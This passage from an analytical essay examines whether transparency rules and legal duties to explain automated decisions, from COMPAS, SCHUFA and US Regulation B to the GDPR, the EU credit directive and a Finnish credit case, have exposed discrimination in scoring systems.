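Secrecy did make it harder to settle whether COMPAS itself uses race. ProPublica's claim that it does relied on ProPublica's own linear model. In 2018 Rudin, Wang and Coker replied that this model assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line, whereas COMPAS appears to use a curve. When they used a suitable curve, they found little sign that the score depended on race except through age and criminal history. But they could not be sure, because they had to reconstruct the score from outside and lacked many of its possible inputs. Even the number of inputs was in doubt, since the questionnaire has 137 items but the developer said the risk score uses only six.

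Rudin, Wang and Coker also found people with long criminal records and very low scores. Clerks may have entered their data wrongly, or the scores may have reflected information that outsiders could not see. A defendant with a published scorecard could add up the points and find such a mistake. They argued that secrecy was therefore itself a form of unfairness, and that the debate had focused too much on group statistics. Their argument is convincing for errors in individual scores, though ProPublica found the gap that started the debate without seeing the formula.

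ProPublica's report led to no correction comparable to the Dutch one. Two months later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep considering COMPAS in sentencing, provided they received written warnings about its limits.

### Reading rules and counting outcomes

Reading the formula was enough to find a problem only in Austria, where the formula included the protected feature. In the other three cases, somebody had to count how many people in each group had been wrongly suspected. This required a record of each person's group and of who had been wrongly suspected, but it worked just as well on a secret score as on a published one. DUO had the most readable rules, yet it used them for eleven years because nobody who had the rules also had the figures on migration background.

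Readable rules were more useful before and after the count than during it. The Participation Council got age removed from Smart Check before anyone had trained the final model, and DUO's auditors could name the criteria that had produced the gap, which still have to be inferred for COMPAS. Readable rules do not always reveal the cause, as Smart Check's reversal shows. The people who built that model could read it but still could not say with confidence what had gone wrong in the pilot.

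Whether a system was corrected depended more on who had power over it than on how well anyone understood it. Amsterdam had decided in advance to test for bias and was willing to stop, so its pilot lasted only a few months. The authority stopped the Austrian model under data protection law, which it could also have applied to a model with no weight for sex. DUO's students got their money back after journalists embarrassed the government. That government had recently fallen over another benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. ProPublica's reporting on COMPAS attracted at least as much attention, but no single authority was responsible for every court that used the tool.

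These four systems are not a random sample of classifiers in use. Journalists tend to investigate where they already suspect harm, and they can demand records from a public agency but not from a private lender. Agencies also differ in how readily they respond. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere, while Amsterdam handed it over at once, apparently because it was proud of its precautions. The cases therefore cannot show how often readable classifiers discriminate, or whether they do so less than opaque ones, particularly since only one of the four is a secret score, and it comes from a different country and field. However, DUO alone is enough to refute the claim that rules anyone can understand will prevent discrimination.

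## What legal duties to explain decisions have brought to light

Journalists can rarely get a private lender's records, but US lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and people in the European Union can ask how a company reached an automated decision about them. These duties have forced lenders and credit bureaus to disclose more about individual decisions, but they have seldom exposed discrimination. The clearest exception is a Finnish case about a credit score that openly used sex and language.

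### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other features. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender that refuses an application has to state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or that it refused her under its internal policy.

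The reasons must also accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored, according to the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation. Ticking the closest item on a standard form is not enough. In an example from the regulation's appendix of sample forms, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references".

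The law therefore requires lenders' explanations to be faithful, a stricter standard than most post-hoc explanations have to meet. But the explanation can be very short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons and considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice may say "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

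If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The applicant can then check the report for mistakes. The company's name is probably the most useful part of the notice for an applicant who wants the decision reversed, because a provable error in the data is among the strongest grounds for a challenge.

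### How a lender turns a score into reasons

A score adds up many factors, so the lender needs a method for deciding which of them were the principal reasons. The CFPB's commentary allows several methods and describes two. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short.

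Suppose a lender requires 80 points and refuses an applicant who has 73:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 23 | 32 |
| Payment record | 28 | 27 | 34 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 13 | 22 |
| Postcode | 10 | 18 | 15 |
| Total | 73 | 81 | 103 |

Compared with the average applicant who just passed, the rejected applicant is 8 points short on postcode and 3 on income, and slightly ahead on the rest, so her notice would list postcode first. Compared with the average for all applicants, she is 12 points short on income, 7 on credit history, 6 on payment record and 5 on postcode, so a lender that gives three reasons would leave postcode out. Yet postcode is the only factor on which matching the average applicant who just passed would have got her the loan.

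Both notices are accurate under a method the commentary allows, so a lender can leave a suspected proxy out of its notices without lying. This score has only four factors, so a notice that listed four reasons would include the postcode. Real scores may use dozens of factors, most of which will never appear in a notice.

### Why true reasons can hide indirect discrimination

Even a notice that names the postcode proves little about discrimination, because the hypothetical bank with three rules would give the same true reason in a city where its postcode rule affected both groups equally. "Length of residence" might count mainly against recent immigrants, but a refused immigrant can't tell from her letter how often it counts against other applicants.

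Most US lenders couldn't tell her either, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask applicants about race outside mortgage lending, so they have no direct record of how many people in each group they refuse. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to collect and report this information, which lets researchers compare groups. In 2023 mortgage lenders still refused applicants of colour more often than white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a consumer group that is helping to sue the CFPB. That finding came from pooled records of thousands of decisions, and no borrower could have reached it from refusal notices.

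### Indirect discrimination in federal credit law

For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognised liability for disparate impact, or indirect discrimination. The CFPB ended this with its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026. The agency now holds that the ECOA does not cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

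Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders and now looked instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A lender that picks a postcode rule to exclude an ethnic group still breaks the law. But a refusal notice is poor evidence of intent, because the lender does not have to say why it uses a factor.

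Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the act, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The other plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, which test lenders' models for discrimination. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in October. The Fair Housing Act also applies to home loans, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this act does cover disparate impact.

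States have their own laws. Fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued in September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That objection seems weaker when a lender only compares the results of several near-equal models by race and then uses one that ignores race.

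Federal bank supervisors are still concerned about proxies. In November 2026, according to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported an earlier warning by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, that such risks grow when a bank can't tell how its model uses the data. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

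It is unclear what an examiner could do after finding such a proxy. The OCC told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact. If a bank uses rent records because they predict repayment, and those records also correlate with race, an examiner who follows the CFPB's current reading of the ECOA would have no violation to report. A US borrower now has a firm right to true reasons, but federal agencies no longer enforce the rule that would have made some of those reasons unlawful.

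### The European right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles someone subject to an automated decision to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. The right is clearest for decisions under Article 22, which covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of an online loan.

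A company could try to avoid this by having an employee approve each result. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Credit bureaus argued that they only compute scores and leave the decision to the lender. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 in a case against SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. It held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

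In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the court explained what a credit bureau has to disclose. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check rated her as too risky. Dun & Bradstreet did not want to reveal how the check worked. The court ruled that it must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

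Trade secrecy does not excuse a company from answering. If it believes an explanation would reveal a secret, it has to show the material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking. That person may therefore never see some of the details. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

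The words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness, which common explanation methods may not provide. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared the demands of several areas of European law with what such methods can do. They concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that the available methods did not fully meet the requirements of any area, especially for correctness. A counterfactual also meets the court's standard only in part. If the bureau tells the woman that a longer credit history would have helped, that may be true, but she still doesn't learn whether being a man would have helped too.

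### SCHUFA and the German courts

Critics long called SCHUFA's score a black box, according to ntv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026). In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided, under pre-GDPR law, that SCHUFA could keep its formula secret, including the weights. On 21 October 2026 the same court took a very different view of secrecy in four new cases, although SCHUFA formally won all four.

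In 2023, SCHUFA sent the four claimants letters that listed their stored data, the scores sent to companies over the previous year, and a risk rating for each type of data. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the scores. A court in Dresden largely agreed with them, but the federal court set aside its judgments and told it to hear the cases again. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that SCHUFA therefore doesn't have to give them any more information for now.

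The written reasons favour consumers more than the result does. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, sets out what they require:

- When a company's decision about a customer really depended on the score, SCHUFA must disclose its rating for each type of data and the relative weight of those ratings.
- It can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret.
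- Six regional appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers.

The first condition could still exclude many people, because a borrower rarely knows whether her bank relied on the score or on something else, such as her salary. The federal court also doubted that the right covers the score people are most likely to have seen, the "base score", which SCHUFA computes only for consumers' own information.

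None of the four cases was about discrimination, but the judgments show that SCHUFA uses data relevant to it. One type, called general data, covers date of birth, sex and the number of addresses a person has used in business. In some circumstances SCHUFA also uses address data. The parties dispute how much each type affects the scores.

Explaining the weight of each type of data would not show whether sex affects the score. Suppose SCHUFA told a man that his general data had lowered his score considerably. The cause could be his age, his sex or his frequent moves, and he would need a separate weight for each to tell which. Merging categories before running SHAP can hide a feature in the same way. A claimant who suspects sex discrimination would do better to ask what his score would have been if he were a woman.

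SCHUFA is meanwhile rebuilding its old scoring model. Since March 2026 it has offered consumers a score between 100 and 999, which adds up points for twelve published criteria, including missed payments, recent loans, the age of a person's oldest bank account and how long they have lived at their current address. Because the model is a scorecard, people can see where they lost points. In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the October rulings as outdated because of the new model, and considers the rulings dangerous for the future.

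The twelve criteria include neither age nor sex. But someone who recently moved to Germany cannot have had a German bank account or address for long, and young people are at a similar disadvantage. The list of criteria does not contain the figures needed to judge whether the score treats either group worse overall and, if so, whether its ability to predict defaults justifies this.

### New rights for borrowers and others

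Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply a new consumer credit directive, which covers most personal loans but not mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and have the lender review the decision. The lender also has to tell a refused applicant that it used automated processing.

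These rights are broader than those in the GDPR in that they apply even when automated processing is only part of the assessment, so a borrower does not have to prove that the score decided the outcome. Her claim is also against the lender, which knows how it used the score. The directive forbids lenders to use data about ethnicity or health in the assessment, but they can still use a proxy for either.

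Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends a similar right beyond credit. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, welfare and credit scoring. If a decision based on one of these systems seriously affects someone, they can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it will probably matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

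The act originally scheduled Article 86 to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The Commission did not propose postponing Article 86, but the article has little to apply to until those rules take effect. Like the credit directive, Article 86 is too new for anyone to know whether people will discover discrimination by using it.

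### The Finnish credit case

In 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused a Finnish man credit for an online purchase. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not looked into his income. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took his case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which decided it in March 2018.

The company's scoring system gave people points for their sex, first language, age and place of residence, according to how common payment defaults were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

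The tribunal found that the company had discriminated against him by judging him on other people's payment records instead of his own. It prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000 if the company continued. The higher default rates among men and Finnish speakers did not excuse the score. Austria's employment service had similarly defended its weight for women by arguing that the weight only described the labour market.

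Here, knowing the scoring factors was nearly enough to prove discrimination. Two applicants who differed only in sex would have received different decisions, so nobody had to compare refusal rates for men and women. But the system used protected features openly, which few lenders would do today. If the company had used only the man's postcode, it would have disclosed a factor with no obvious link to sex or language.

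The case also depended on an authority with the power and expertise to challenge the company. The right to an explanation mattered less. Finland's data protection ombudsman did not order the company to improve what it told applicants about its automated decisions until 2019, a year after the tribunal had found discrimination.

### Gathering evidence one person at a time

Freiesleben and colleagues expect more from individual rights. They argue that EU law already gives people some rights to the kinds of evidence that should get a decision reversed, such as proof that the data behind it are wrong. A borrower can use the GDPR to get a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected. Their argument works well for errors, and the Finnish case suggests that it also works for direct discrimination if the explanation covers every factor and someone asks about the protected ones.

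The right to see one's own data is much less useful for proving indirect discrimination. A refused borrower must show that a neutral rule hurts her group more, which requires other people's data as well as her own, and she has no right to theirs. People can instead each request their own data and pool it. In 2018 a German campaign called OpenSCHUFA asked people to request their credit records from SCHUFA and donate them for analysis, and a few thousand did. But people who suspect that their score is wrong are more likely to take part, so the donations could not show how SCHUFA scored the population as a whole.

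European courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to make up for missing information. In a 1989 case, employees of the Danish company Danfoss could not tell how their pay was set. The Court of Justice ruled that if women earned less on average under such an opaque system, the employer had to prove that it was not discriminating. In 2012 the court considered the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected for a software job without an interview or a reason. It held that she had no right to see the successful applicant's file, but that the company's refusal to give any information could count as evidence of discrimination.

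The same reasoning could help borrowers, since a lender that can't or won't explain its score would risk losing the case for that reason. But the women at Danfoss also had average pay figures for a fairly large number of employees, and a refused borrower has no equivalent. A regulator could supply one, as auditors did for the Dutch student grant checks, by matching a lender's decisions with official population records and publishing only the totals for each group. Borrowers could then use their right to an explanation to ask which factors had produced any gap between groups, and the lender would have to justify those factors.
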